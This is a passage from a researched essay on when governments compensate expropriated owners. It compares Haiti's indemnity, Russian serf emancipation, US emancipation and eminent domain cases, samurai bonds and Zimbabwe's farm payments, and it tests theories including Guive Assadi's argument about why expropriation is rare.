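People enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by revolt and declared Haiti independent in 1804. On 17 April 1825 King Charles X of France signed an ordinance recognising the new state on condition that it pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists and halve its customs duties on French trade. He sent warships to deliver the terms, and President Jean-Pierre Boyer signed.

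The first of five annual instalments was 30 million francs, about six times the Haitian government's income that year, according to a 2022 New York Times investigation. Haiti borrowed 30 million from French bankers, who kept 6 million as their fee, and its treasury could not cover the shortfall. It then owed both the former colonists and the bankers, which historians call the double debt. In 1838 France halved the remaining 120 million, bringing the total to 90 million. (Diario Libre's *Francia, Haití es "su" problema* (2026) dates the reduction to 1830, which is too early.) Much of the money came from taxes on coffee grown by Haitian peasants, so former slaves and their children were paying the people who had owned them.

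Sabah's *Fransa'nın Haiti tazminatı mercek altında* (2025) reports that the New York Times traced 64 years of payments, worth about $560 million today, and estimated that Haiti's economy lost between $21 billion and $115 billion over two centuries. The lower figure assumes that the money would have grown as slowly as Haiti's economy actually did, and the higher one assumes that Haiti would have grown as fast as its neighbours. Caribbean National Weekly says the payments went on until 1947, but by then Haiti was repaying later loans from French and American banks, part of which had refinanced the earlier debt.

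On the ordinance's 200th anniversary in April 2025, President Emmanuel Macron said that France had put a price on Haiti's freedom. He announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians but did not directly address Haiti's demands for reparations, according to the Associated Press in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). The commission had published nothing by February 2026, when *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (Odigène, 2026) described its disagreements with a separate Haitian committee on reparations and the unequal funding of the two bodies. The commission was due to submit its work to Macron in December 2026.

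On 3 December the National Assembly approved a bill to create two committees, one of which would assess what France owes Haiti and how it might return the money. The vote was 134 to none, with 49 abstentions, according to LCP's *Esclavage* (2026). The bill must still pass the Senate, and it creates no right to compensation, according to ABC Color's *Diputado de Martinica celebra resolución de propuesta de daños por esclavitud* (2026). The former colonists had begun to receive money within a few years of the ordinance. France also compensated slaveholders elsewhere, voting 126 million francs in 1849 to the owners of the slaves it had freed in its remaining colonies in 1848.

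### Russia

In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million serfs, peasants bound to private landowners. He relied on these landowners to serve as army officers and keep order in the countryside. But he feared revolt, and in 1856 he had told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. His officials also did not want to create millions of landless labourers, so most freed serfs received land and had to pay for it.

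The price of the land depended on the rent that the serfs had owed. If a peasant owed 9 roubles a year, officials priced his land at 150 roubles, the sum that would yield 9 roubles a year at 6 percent. He paid a fifth of this, 30 roubles, to the landowner, and the state advanced the other 120, mostly in bonds. The peasant then owed the state 7.20 roubles a year for 49 years, or about 353 roubles in total. The village was jointly responsible for the payments, which gave his neighbours a reason to stop him leaving.

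Peasants had to pay about 867 million roubles for land that, by one widely quoted estimate, would have sold for 544 million in the 1850s. The gap was widest in the less fertile north, where many serfs had earned their rent as craftsmen or hired workers in the towns. Because the price was based on that rent, they paid for their own labour as well as the land. The economist Evsey Domar questioned the comparison in 1989, partly because records of land prices from the time are poor, but basing the price on rent did benefit landowners whose serfs earned money away from the farm.

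Many villages fell behind with their payments, which the government reduced in the 1880s. During the revolution of 1905, peasants burned manor houses and seized land. That November, Nicholas II halved the payments for 1906 and abolished them from January 1907. The landowners had received their bonds decades earlier, so the state could cancel the payments without taking anything from the nobility.

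### The United States

Congress abolished slavery with compensation only in Washington, D.C. An act of April 1862 offered owners who swore loyalty to the Union an average of up to $300 for each enslaved person. Commissioners hired a Baltimore slave dealer to help with valuations and approved 930 petitions covering 2,989 people. A few claimants were Black, including Gabriel Coakley, who had bought his wife and children to protect them and collected $1,489 for eight members of his family. Congress offered the freed people up to $100 each, but only if they emigrated.

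President Lincoln also proposed federal payments to slave states that had stayed in the Union if they freed their slaves gradually. Their representatives refused in 1862, probably because they thought slavery would survive the war. The Thirteenth Amendment freed the remaining slaves in Kentucky and Delaware in December 1865, and loyal owners there got nothing. The Constitution normally requires compensation for property taken for public use, but in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited any payment for the loss of slaves. Southern slaveholders had held the same kind of title as the owners in Washington who were paid, but they had lost the war.

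Some freed people briefly received land. In January 1865 General William Sherman, whose army had just crossed Georgia, set aside a strip of the Atlantic coast for Black families, in plots of up to 40 acres. By summer about 40,000 people had settled on 400,000 acres that white planters had abandoned. They held only possessory titles, which let them stay until Congress settled who owned the land. President Andrew Johnson, who succeeded Lincoln that April, pardoned most former Confederates and restored their land. In October General Oliver Howard, head of the federal agency for freed people, had to tell the settlers on Edisto Island in South Carolina that the planters were coming back. Soldiers later evicted many settlers who would not sign contracts to work for the planters.

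Existing law favored the planters, who had registered deeds and a presidential pardon, over the settlers, who had a general's order. Congress could have changed that law, and several Republicans proposed dividing the planters' estates, but most of their colleagues would not go so far against private property.

Black Americans who had bought land at federal tax sales fared better. During the war the government seized property on the South Carolina coast for unpaid taxes and sold it. Robert Smalls, who had escaped slavery by sailing a Confederate ship to the Union navy, bought the house in Beaufort where his owner had lived. The previous owners' family sued for it, and the Supreme Court ruled for Smalls in 1878, after federal troops had stopped protecting the state's Republican government. White Americans had bought land at the same sales, so a ruling against him would have threatened their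 titles too.

### Japan

Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who lived mainly on stipends of rice from their lords. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which replaced the shogun's government with one that ruled in the emperor's name, the new leaders abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends. These took up about a third of government spending, so ending them would save a great deal, unlike India's later abolition of its princes' pensions. From 1873 the government also conscripted commoners, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

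The Japanese government first taxed the stipends and invited samurai to exchange them for money. In August 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and gave each holder a bond worth several years' stipend. The government would pay interest on the bonds and redeem them over thirty years. The last column below is the size of the bond multiplied by its interest rate.

| Yearly stipend | Bond, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
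|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 yen | 11.5–14 | 7% | 81–98% |
| 100 to under 1,000 yen | 7.75–11 | 6% | 47–66% |
| 1,000 yen or more | 5–7.5 | 5% | 25–38% |

The richest lost most on paper, but the roughly 500 people in the top group, mainly former lords, received bonds averaging about 60,000 yen, which still paid 3,000 yen a year. They invested much of this in a new bank. The 260,000 or so people in the lowest group received bonds averaging 415 yen, which paid 29 yen a year. That was 8 sen a day, about a third of what a poorly paid labourer in Tokyo earned. Earlier cuts had already shrunk their stipends, and inflation in the late 1870s further reduced the value of the interest. Many sold their bonds or lost the money in business.

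In March 1876 the government had also forbidden samurai to wear swords. That October former samurai rebelled in Kumamoto, Akizuki and Hagi, and the army suppressed each revolt within weeks. Early in 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the Restoration, marched out of Kagoshima in the far south-west with an army that eventually numbered at least 30,000. Conscripts had defeated him by September.

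The government had already treated Kagoshima's samurai unusually well. Many of them received bonds paying 10 percent, officially because they had been able to buy and sell their stipends. Their governor had lobbied for this rate, and ministers from other regions resented it. Fear of rebellion probably helped Kagoshima get these better terms, but the terms did not prevent the revolt. Samurai elsewhere could not appeal to a court and had no constitutional promise like India's, but the government gave them bonds because it did not want all of them as enemies at once.

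### Zimbabwe

From 2000, Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe seized the farms of about 4,000 white farmers. Settler governments had taken much of this land from Black Africans, but many of the farmers had bought their farms after independence in 1980. A constitutional amendment of 2005 barred the farmers from challenging the seizures in court. In 2008 a tribunal set up by southern African states ruled in their favour, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's leaders later suspended the tribunal.

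In July 2020 Zimbabwe's government signed the Global Compensation Deed, which promised the former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements but not for the land itself. The government missed its deadline to pay half the money within a year, then changed the terms to 1 percent in cash and 99 percent in bonds that mature in two to ten years and pay 2 percent interest.

Under these terms, a farmer with an approved claim of $500,000 gets $5,000 in cash and $495,000 in bonds. A buyer who wanted a return of 10 percent a year would pay only about $250,000 for those bonds if all of them matured in ten years. Zimbabwe has been in default on its foreign debts since 1999, so buyers might well demand a higher return.

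A smaller group of farms belonged to foreigners whose governments had signed investment treaties with Zimbabwe. The constitution entitles these owners to payment for the land as well as the improvements, according to the Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million as compensation programme for former commercial farmers*. The table shows the position by September 2026.

| | Farms protected by treaty | Other farms |
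|---|---|---|
| What the government pays for | Land and improvements | Improvements only |
| Total claims | $130.5 million for 93 farms | $3.5 billion under the deed |
| Form of payment | Money from the yearly budget | 1% cash and 99% bonds |
| Paid so far | $40 million | $12.6 million in cash and $508 million in bonds |

The figures for the other farms come from ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026), which counts 623 farmers paid. In August The Zimbabwe Mail had reported a larger sum, $716.8 million in bonds. The lower figure of about $521 million may leave out farmers who had not yet accepted, since the deputy finance minister said that payments came through after farmers had "accepted and subscribed to the bonds", according to New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026).

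Owners with treaty protection had thus received nearly a third of their claims in money, while the others had received less than half of one percent of the deed's total in cash. But even the protected owners were not paid promptly. In 2009 international arbitrators awarded a group of Dutch farmers about €8 million, which Zimbabwe did not pay. By 2026 it had settled in full for only 16 of the 93 farms, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026).

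Zimbabwe's government began paying in earnest when it wanted its foreign creditors to reduce or reschedule its debts. Nearly all the treaty-protected owners came from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and Denmark, which all belong to the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments with which Zimbabwe has to negotiate. The treaties probably explain why these owners got better terms, and the debt talks probably explain the timing. The deed gave nothing to the hundreds of thousands of Black farm workers who lost their jobs and often their homes.

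### Power and law

Power explains better than law which owners were paid. Governments paid owners when they needed their cooperation or feared their resistance, or when a stronger state backed the owners, as France backed the colonists. Slaveholders in Washington and Georgia had equally good titles before the war, but only those in Washington received compensation. The farmers who won their case in 2008 gained little from their legal claim because they lacked the power to enforce it.

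Law mattered more once a government had decided to pay compensation. It determined how British slaveholders shared their compensation with creditors, and which Zimbabwean farmers could claim for land. The freed people of Jamaica could not have made even a weak legal claim, because under the law the price of their labour belonged to someone else.

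## Eminent domain in American cities and farmland

An American government that takes somebody's house or field has to pay for it, whereas nineteenth-century governments could choose whether to pay the people whose slaves they freed or whose stipends they abolished. The power to take property for public use is called eminent domain, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution limits it with the words "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". This clause gives a poor widow the same formal protection as a bank, but how much it is worth to her depends on what courts accept as a public use and how they calculate the payment.

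### Public use and just compensation

Many state courts in the nineteenth century read "public use" literally. A legislature could take land for a road, or for a railway that had to carry anyone who paid, because the public would use it. Judges found this rule hard to apply because they had to decide how much of the public needed access, and at what price. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), Justice John Paul Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the Court had adopted a broader test of "public purpose" by 1896. The Court later upheld takings for irrigation ditches and a mining company's aerial bucket line. Even under this test, a government may not take one person's property only to give it to another private owner.

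Courts usually measure just compensation by market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Suppose a couple own a house that would sell for $200,000, but they would not leave for less than $260,000 because her mother lives next door and his customers live on the same street. If the city takes the house and pays them $200,000, they lose $60,000 by their own valuation. Most people whose homes a government condemns probably lose something this way, because owners who valued their house at no more than the market price would often have sold it already.

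When the government takes a shop, the shopkeeper usually gets nothing for goodwill, although a few states, including California, pay for it. A tenant with a long lease at a low rent may have a claim, but a month-to-month tenant does not. Since 1970, agencies that use federal money for projects that displace people have had to pay those people's moving costs and give them some help with new housing. Residents are not paid for the loss of their neighbourhood, because nobody holds title to it. In his dissent in *Kelo*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "no compensation is possible" for what the land means to the people who live on it, or for the indignity of uprooting them.

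### Urban renewal

After the Second World War the federal government paid cities to clear slums and pass the land to developers, a policy known as urban renewal. One early project covered Area B, a district of south-west Washington where 5,012 people lived, 97.5 percent of them Black. Surveyors found that 64.3 percent of the homes were beyond repair, more than half had only outside toilets, and 29.3 percent had no electricity. Planners wanted to clear the whole area, keep some land for streets and schools, and lease or sell the rest to private developers, who would have to let at least a third of the new homes at low rents.

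The owners of a department store in Area B sued, arguing that their building was not a slum and that the government was taking it from one businessman to benefit another. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Berman v. Parker* (1954). Justice William Douglas wrote that once a legislature had identified a public purpose, judges had only an "extremely narrow" role. Planners could treat the district as a whole and take sound buildings along with bad ones, since otherwise each owner could hold up the plan. Tenants had even weaker grounds for a legal challenge because they owned none of the buildings.

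Carpenter and Ross (2007), in *Victimizing the Vulnerable*, report that urban renewal displaced an estimated 177,000 families and 66,000 single people between 1949 and 1963. The programme produced only 48,000 new homes in those years, 20,000 of them low-cost. Miller (2017) writes in National Geographic that many cities built offices, shopping malls, hospitals and universities on the land instead.

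The sources disagree about what share of the displaced families were not white. Carpenter and Ross give 78 percent of the families whose race officials recorded, while Thomas quotes a book that gives 63 percent for the same years. Both figures are several times the nonwhite share of the national population, which was about 11 percent in 1960, though the share in big cities was higher. The psychiatrist Mindy Fullilove calculated that Black Americans were five times more likely to be displaced than their share of the population would imply, according to Planetizen's *Eminent Domain's 'Devastating' Impact On African-Americans*.

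The most detailed count is in Nelson, Cebul and colleagues' *Renewing Inequality* (2017), a set of maps recording more than 300,000 families that cities reported displacing between 1955 and 1966. In Baltimore, 74 percent of more than 8,600 displaced families were families of colour, according to the maps' publisher, the University of Richmond (2017). The true totals are higher because the counts omit single adults and federal funding continued for eight more years, according to the project's notes, *Renewing Inequality Data*. The notes put the number of people displaced at more than a million.

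Clearing these districts may still have benefited the cities. The economists William Collins and Katharine Shester found in 2013 that urban renewal raised incomes and property values in cities that received more money for it. But families who had to move before the new buildings went up would have shared little of that gain.

### Poletown

In 1980 General Motors told Detroit that it would build a Cadillac factory there if the city could supply a 500-acre site by May 1981. Unemployment in the city had reached 18 percent, and Chrysler had just closed a large plant nearby. Mayor Coleman Young chose Poletown, a working-class neighbourhood of Polish and Black families with 1,400 houses, 144 businesses and 16 churches. It was declining but not blighted by the standards of the time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society's *Poletown Neighborhood Council v Detroit*. The Society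 says that more than 6,000 people lived there. Somin (2004) reports in *Overcoming Poletown* that the city later counted a little over 4,200 people it had relocated.

The residents who objected had few allies. Unions, the main newspapers and most left-wing activists supported the mayor, and the Catholic hierarchy sold its churches to the city. Many residents accepted generous relocation payments. A new state law let the city knock down buildings before settling the price, so those who stayed lived among demolition, arson and crime.

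The Michigan Supreme Court heard the residents' case, *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit*, on 3 March 1981 and ruled against them ten days later, by five votes to two. The majority held that the new jobs and taxes were a clear public benefit and that the gain to General Motors was incidental. Justice James Ryan wrote in dissent that "what General Motors wanted, General Motors got".

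GM paid $8 million for the land. The project cost nearly $300 million, mostly from state and federal funds, and the factory provided about half of the 6,000 jobs the city had hoped for. That is nearly $100,000 of public money per job. Some owners won higher payments in court. An oil company whose property the city had valued at $350,000 won $5 million at trial.

Somin, who had co-written a brief asking the court to overrule Poletown, criticises the 1981 judges for never requiring GM to provide the jobs that justified the taking. A Michigan appeals court confirmed in 1989 that a company does not even have to commit to building the factory. Somin argues that this encourages companies and officials to exaggerate the benefits, since nobody holds them to their estimates.

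When Wayne County tried to condemn land near Detroit's airport for a business park, nineteen suits against owners who had refused its offers reached the Michigan Supreme Court. In *Wayne County v Hathcock* (2004), the court overruled Poletown and decided for the owners. General economic benefit no longer justified taking land for a private company. The court still allowed such transfers if there was an extreme public necessity, if the public kept control over how the new owner used the land, or if the government chose the land because of its condition, such as a slum.

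### Kelo v. New London

New London, Connecticut, lost a naval centre with more than 1,500 jobs in 1996. Two years later its unemployment rate was nearly double the state's, and the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. A private non-profit company that the city had put in charge of planning proposed a hotel, offices, shops and about 80 new homes on 90 acres. Most owners sold. Nine refused to give up their 15 properties, including Susette Kelo, who prized her view of the water, and Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since she was born there in 1918.

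The city did not claim that these houses were in bad condition. It planned to demolish the homes of three of the owners on one parcel but spare the Italian Dramatic Club, a private club on the same parcel.

The Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. Stevens reasoned that promoting economic growth is a traditional job of government and that he saw no principled way to distinguish it from clearing slums or irrigating dry land. The city had also adopted its plan before it knew which companies would get most of the land, which made it hard to accuse the city of favouring them. Stevens refused to require the city to show with reasonable certainty that the benefits would arrive. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined him, but added that courts should strike down takings clearly meant to favour a private party.

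Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied in dissent that nearly any lawful use of land brings the public some incidental benefit, so the words "for public use" no longer excluded anything. She expected the gains to go to people with political influence, including large corporations and developers.

Most of the benefits New London expected did not arrive. The developer could not finance the project, and in 2009 Pfizer announced it was leaving the city. The cleared land stood empty for well over a decade. The city later chose part of Fort Trumbull for a public recreation centre, a use that even O'Connor would have accepted. Kelo settled for about $442,000, several times the original offer, and supporters moved her house to another street.

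Stevens had noted that states could set stricter limits than the Constitution does. According to City Journal's *Robin Hood in Reverse*, 43 states passed reforms after the ruling, though New York did not. Some reforms, such as Florida's, barred nearly all takings for private development. Many others still let cities take "blighted" property and defined blight so loosely that an ordinary neighbourhood could qualify. Somin had warned before Kelo that an exception for blight might bring back the same takings under another name, and he later judged most of the new state laws ineffective.

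*Berman* had allowed Washington to remove nearly 4,900 Black residents, but it provoked no comparable wave of state laws. One likely reason is that homeowners across the country could imagine themselves in Kelo's place. She owned a well-kept house and had done nothing except refuse to sell it. *Kelo* made millions of voters fear that their homes could be taken next, whereas white homeowners in the 1950s had little reason to think that slum clearance would reach them.

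### Who loses their homes

In their dissents, O'Connor and Thomas predicted that takings for private development would fall mostly on people with little political power. Carpenter and Ross tested this prediction in the journal article *Testing O'Connor and Thomas* (2009). They worked for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that had represented Kelo. Using 2000 census data, they compared 184 areas where governments had used eminent domain for private development, or had designated land for it, with the surrounding communities.

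| | Project areas | Surrounding communities |
|---|---|---|
| Minority residents | 58% | 45% |
| Residents in poverty | 25% | 16% |
| Less than a high school diploma | 34% | 24% |
| Renters | 58% | 45% |
| Median income | $18,936 | $23,113 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the sample was not random. The Institute for Justice had a database of 348 such projects that included homes, and Carpenter and Ross used the 53 percent for which they could find maps. Their figures also describe everyone in each area, including people who never lost a home. Residents of 19 of the areas were mostly white and middle-class. One was Lake Zurich, Illinois, where the village filed condemnation suits against some owners and then acquired 34 properties by what its administrator called "mutual agreement". Counting only the cases that reach judgment would miss such sales under threat.

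The institute (Institute for Justice, 2015) later did a similar study of New York City, and the City Journal article reports that takings there also affected less affluent people more.

Carpenter and Ross state that their data do not show that governments deliberately target poor or minority residents. Planners may simply look for cheap land. Reason's *Rich, White Property Owners Disproportionately Hurt by Eminent Domain Abuse* calls such gaps "pretty much inevitable" if the aim is to find land that could bring in more taxes or jobs, because a poor district has more room for improvement. For example, a new shopping centre might be worth $15 million to a city, and the homes in its way might cost $10 million in a poor district or $40 million in a rich one. The city would gain $5 million by clearing the poor district and lose $25 million by clearing the rich one, even if officials did not know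 who lived in either.

Cheap land probably explains the choice of site for many recent projects, but it does not seem to explain all of urban renewal. The economist Jessica LaVoice found that cities in the urban renewal period were more likely to clear Black neighbourhoods than white ones with similar housing and economic conditions. Planners' motives matter less to the residents than to a court. Compensation is based on market value, so it protects owners roughly in proportion to what they already have, and poor neighbourhoods remain the cheapest to take.

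Niedt (2011), in *Comment on Carpenter and Ross (2009)*, accepts that their numbers are useful but thinks the critical urban theory they cite does not fit their normative framework. Critical theorists usually object to displacement by private landlords and developers as well as by government. A ban on eminent domain would not stop a landlord from selling a building and evicting everyone in it, and most residents of the areas studied were renters. Carpenter (2011) replied in the same journal.

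### Bruce's Beach

In 1912 Willa Bruce, a Black woman, bought beachfront land in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, where she and her husband Charles ran a resort for Black visitors. White neighbours harassed them and their guests. In 1924 the city began proceedings to condemn their land and nearby lots, saying it needed a park. The Bruces asked for $120,000 and received $14,500. The city demolished the resort and left the site undeveloped for decades.

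The land eventually passed to Los Angeles County. In 2021 California passed a law that allowed the county to return it, and in 2022 the county gave it to the couple's great-grandsons. They leased it back to the county and in 2023 sold it for nearly $20 million. The sale price is one measure of what the family lost in almost a century without the beachfront land, but it includes none of the income they might have earned from the resort.

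Several unusual circumstances made this possible. A public body still owned the land, so no private owner had to give it up. The victims had identifiable heirs, and protests over the police murder of George Floyd in 2020 had drawn attention to the case. The city also took lots from other Black families, but those became part of a city park, and the families' heirs have not recovered them. Families who rented homes in cleared districts are even less likely to receive anything, because they never owned property that could be returned.

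### Pipelines and power lines

Farmers in South Dakota stopped a taking before it happened. Summit Carbon Solutions, an Iowa company, planned a pipeline of about 2,500 miles to carry carbon dioxide from Midwestern ethanol plants to North Dakota for burial. Federal tax credits of up to $85 a tonne would pay for much of the project. Ethanol producers supported the plan, and many landowners sold Summit an easement, the right to lay the pipe across their land. Others refused because they feared leaks or damage to their fields, or because they thought a private company should not be able to force them. In 2023 Summit filed scores of condemnation suits against them.

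The owners fought the company in court and in elections. In June 2024 more than a dozen sitting South Dakota legislators lost Republican primaries, many of them to critics of the pipeline. State law allowed a pipeline company to condemn land only if it was a common carrier, a business that carries goods for the general public, and in August the state Supreme Court held that Summit had not shown that it was one. In November voters rejected a law that would have made it harder for counties to restrict carbon dioxide pipelines. The following March, Governor Larry Rhoden signed a ban on the use of eminent domain for such pipelines.

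Landowners in Iowa faced the same company but were less successful. The legislature passed a bill in 2025 to limit eminent domain for these pipelines, but Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed it. Ethanol is a larger industry in Iowa than in South Dakota, so restricting the pipeline would have cost the state more.

Power lines are harder for owners to resist. Data centres, many of them built for AI, have sharply increased demand for electricity, especially in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, chose the utility PSEG to build a line of about 67 miles through three Maryland counties. PJM said the region needed the line to keep the supply reliable as demand grew and older power stations closed. Many farmers on the route refused to let surveyors in. PSEG sued them, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered the first group to give access, although the state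 had not yet approved the line. Maryland's Public Service Commission scheduled its decision for 2027.

Texas regulators decided in April 2025 to build extra-high-voltage lines to the Permian Basin in the west of the state, where oil producers and data centres want more power. Landowners on the proposed routes have objected to the towers, but a utility can condemn an easement once the regulators have approved a route.

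The law partly explains the contrast with the carbon pipeline. An electricity line that serves the public meets even the narrowest nineteenth-century definition of public use, so its opponents have to challenge the route or the need for the line, whereas Summit had to prove that it served the public at all. The compensation requirement also gives opponents little leverage, because the utility can pay market value for a strip of farmland and pass the cost on to its customers.

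The owners who won also had political power that the residents of Area B and Poletown lacked. South Dakota's landowners lived in many legislative districts and voted in primaries where a few hundred votes could remove an incumbent. Their cause appealed to conservatives who cared about property rights and to environmentalists who distrusted the pipeline, and the company they opposed promised the state nothing it urgently needed. They had several years to organise before anyone dug up their land, while Poletown's residents had a few months. Maryland's farmers have time and sympathetic local officials, but many of the people who will use the electricity live elsewhere. Farmers in Carroll County can vote against Maryland's governor, but they have no vote over PJM or the Virginia officials who approved the data centres.

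## What the cases share and where they differ

South Dakota's landowners could vote out the legislators who sided with the pipeline company. Few owners in the earlier cases had comparable power. The table compares the holders in all eight cases, with four rows for conquest because its outcomes ranged from royal pensions to near-extermination.

| Holders | On paper | Taker's gain | Still useful to the taker? | Who could act for them | Shared legal system? | Lost | Paid, and when |
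|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, 1785–1838 | Treaties, a Supreme Court opinion | Cotton land, gold | No, once European rivals had gone | Missionaries, opposition politicians | Partly | All eastern land, thousands of lives | $5 million and western land, under the 1835 treaty |
| Allotted tribes and Osage, 1887–1934 | Treaties, trust plots, oil headrights | Farmland, oil income | No | Federal trustees, who also ran the policy | Yes, as wards | About 90 of 138 million acres | Low prices at the time, large awards from 1980 |
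| Māori, 1840–1939 | Treaty of Waitangi, later Crown titles | Farmland | Until about 1860 | British government, until 1865 | From the 1860s | About nine-tenths of the North Island | Low prices at the time, settlements from the 1990s |
| English lords, 1066–86 | Estates from King Edward's time | Land for Norman followers | No | Nobody | Yes | Over nine-tenths of landed income | Nothing |
| Moctezuma's heirs, from 1521 | Recognition as "natural kings" | Tribute, labour | Yes | Spanish courts and Crown | After the conquest | The empire, but not all their estates | Pensions into the 1930s |
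| Irish Catholics, 1641–1703 | Deeds under English law | Land for creditors and soldiers | Tenants yes, landlords no | Friends at court, an army until 1691 | Yes | About three-quarters of their share of the land | Nothing, though some recovered estates |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, 1803–47 | Nothing that Britain recognised | Sheep pasture | No | Nobody | No | All their land, most of their lives | Some sites returned after 1992 |
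| German Jews, 1933–45 | Deeds, shares, citizenship | Cash, cheap firms | Yes | Foreign governments, for foreign citizens | Yes | Nearly everything, and often their lives | Restitution from 1947 |
| Indian princes, 1950–71 | The Constitution, a court victory | Tiny savings, political credit | As vote-winners, until 1971 | Courts, opposition members | Yes | Pensions and privileges | Nothing |
| British slaveholders and Japanese samurai | Lawful title, hereditary stipends | Abolition in Britain, savings in Japan | Yes, or dangerous | Members of Parliament, rebels | Yes | Enslaved workers, stipends | £20 million from 1835, bonds from 1876 |
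| American owners under eminent domain | Deeds, the Fifth Amendment | Sites for roads, factories and offices | Rarely | Courts, voters | Yes | Homes, shops, neighbourhoods | Market value at the time |

### Testing the taking condition

The taking condition compares what the taker gains with what it loses by using force, disrupting trade and frightening other owners. In most of the cases the gain is obvious because somebody wanted the land. The condition fits the Indian princes poorly because ending their pensions saved almost nothing. It explains that decision only if Indira Gandhi's popularity counts as a gain, and nobody can measure that separately from the decision itself. The condition fits Nazi Germany even worse. The treasury collected billions of marks, but financial gain does not explain why the government went on to murder the owners.

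The condition also fails in several cases if "the taker" means a whole country. New Zealand's confiscations and Detroit's Poletown project were both expensive for the public, but the settlers and General Motors still did well because taxpayers elsewhere paid much of the cost. The condition holds in more cases if it counts only the gains and losses of the people who make the decision or can push others into making it. That version is harder to refute, though, because somebody usually gained.

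The difficulty of taking property by force is the best-supported explanation, because in several conflicts the holders who could still fight did better than similar holders who couldn't. The Irish who held out for terms in 1691 kept their estates, while some Catholics who had surrendered earlier lost theirs. Māori in the King Country kept most of their land for a generation after the government had driven Māori out of the neighbouring Waikato. Kagoshima's samurai got better bonds than samurai elsewhere. These cases don't show that fighting is good policy for the weak, since the Seminole also fought and most of them lost their land or their lives.

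The prospect of lost trade restrains a taker only as far as the particular holder is costly to replace. If an Irish Catholic landlord yielded the government 100 a year and a Protestant would yield 95, replacing him cost the government only 5, however well he ran the estate. Tenants were harder to replace because no others were available in large numbers. This is why conquerors in England and Ireland dispossessed the lords but kept the farmers. The Spanish kept the Aztec nobles because they could not yet collect tribute without them. The treatment of German Jews is the exception. Companies dismissed Jewish managers even though they lost money by doing so, partly because shareholders bore the loss.

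Sharing a legal system with the taker did not reliably protect owners. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi writes that expropriation because of a gap in sophistication has been rational mostly when armies met peoples who did not share their legal system. Tasmania fits this pattern, but the governments that dispossessed Irish Catholics, tribes subject to allotment, German Jews and Indian princes had courts that recognised the owners' titles. Assadi would set aside the Nazis, whose ideology he considers irrational, and he blames Cherokee removal partly on racism. These explanations don't cover Ireland, where Parliament wanted land to pay its debts, or allotment, which settlers and speculators supported because they wanted farms.

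Where the taker and holder shared a legal system, officials usually put the holder in a separate category. An Irish landowner was classed as a papist, an Osage woman as incompetent, and a prince as somebody the President recognised "for the time being". The nearest equivalent for an American homeowner is to have the property labelled "blighted", which helps a city take the house but does not excuse it from paying.

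As the last column of the table shows, governments paid promptly when they needed the holders, feared them or were bound by a rule that also protected everyone else. Otherwise payment came about a century late, if at all, and usually in a form that took nothing from current private owners. By then the new owners' secure titles were an obstacle to restoring the old ones. New Zealand barred its tribunal from recommending the return of private land, the Sioux won money but not the return of the Black Hills, and the Bruce family recovered a beach that belonged to a county.

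### Does taking from one group endanger everyone?

Assadi argues that expropriation is rare mainly because each owner who sees a seizure worries that he may be next. Assadi adds that even owners whose property is left alone suffer, because other people stop working and investing, leaving less to buy. If a seizure did frighten every other owner, weak holders would be safe even after they had nothing left to trade. Assadi's main evidence is what happened in Russia after the Bolsheviks, the communists who took power in October 1917, attacked property in general.

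Under War Communism (1918–21), the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, suppressed private trade and sent brigades into the countryside to take grain. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income from records of sixty industrial and nine agricultural products, along with measures of transport and other activity. National income was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three-fifths below it by 1921. Income per head halved between 1917 and 1919.

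Russia was also fighting a civil war, which makes it hard to separate the damage done by confiscation from the damage done by armies. Markevich and Harrison conclude from the timing of the decline and the industries affected that confiscation and rule by decree probably did more harm than the fighting. Output fell fastest before 1919, the year of the fiercest fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, and the losses were concentrated in sectors the government was nationalising.

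Farmers responded to confiscation by planting less. Suppose a peasant family eats 60 sacks of grain a year and could grow 100. If a brigade will take everything above 60, the family gains nothing from the other 40 sacks, so it plants for 60. A drought that ruins a third of the crop then leaves it with 40 sacks, too few to live on, whereas planting for 100 would have left 67. Russia's harvests were disastrous for three years running, and the third brought the famine of 1921. The government announced in March 1921 that it would let peasants and small firms trade again, and the economy began to recover in 1922.

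War Communism may not deserve the full blame. Markevich and Harrison warn that 1918, on which much of their argument depends, is the worst documented year. The article on the period in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes an economy already in crisis by October 1917, with labour productivity collapsing and output slumping. War alone can also do enormous harm. Production in the Confederacy fell by half during the American Civil War, although its leaders were fighting to preserve property in slaves. But Russia's income fell by 18 percent between 1913 and 1917, less than the 23 percent average for the continental powers, so the First World War does not explain why Russia did so much worse afterwards.

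On balance, Russia is good evidence that a general attack on property ruins an economy. The Bolsheviks confiscated from factory owners, shopkeepers and peasants alike, so hardly any producer could expect to be spared. Mexico is a better test of what happens when a government protects some owners and robs others.

### Mexico's selective protection

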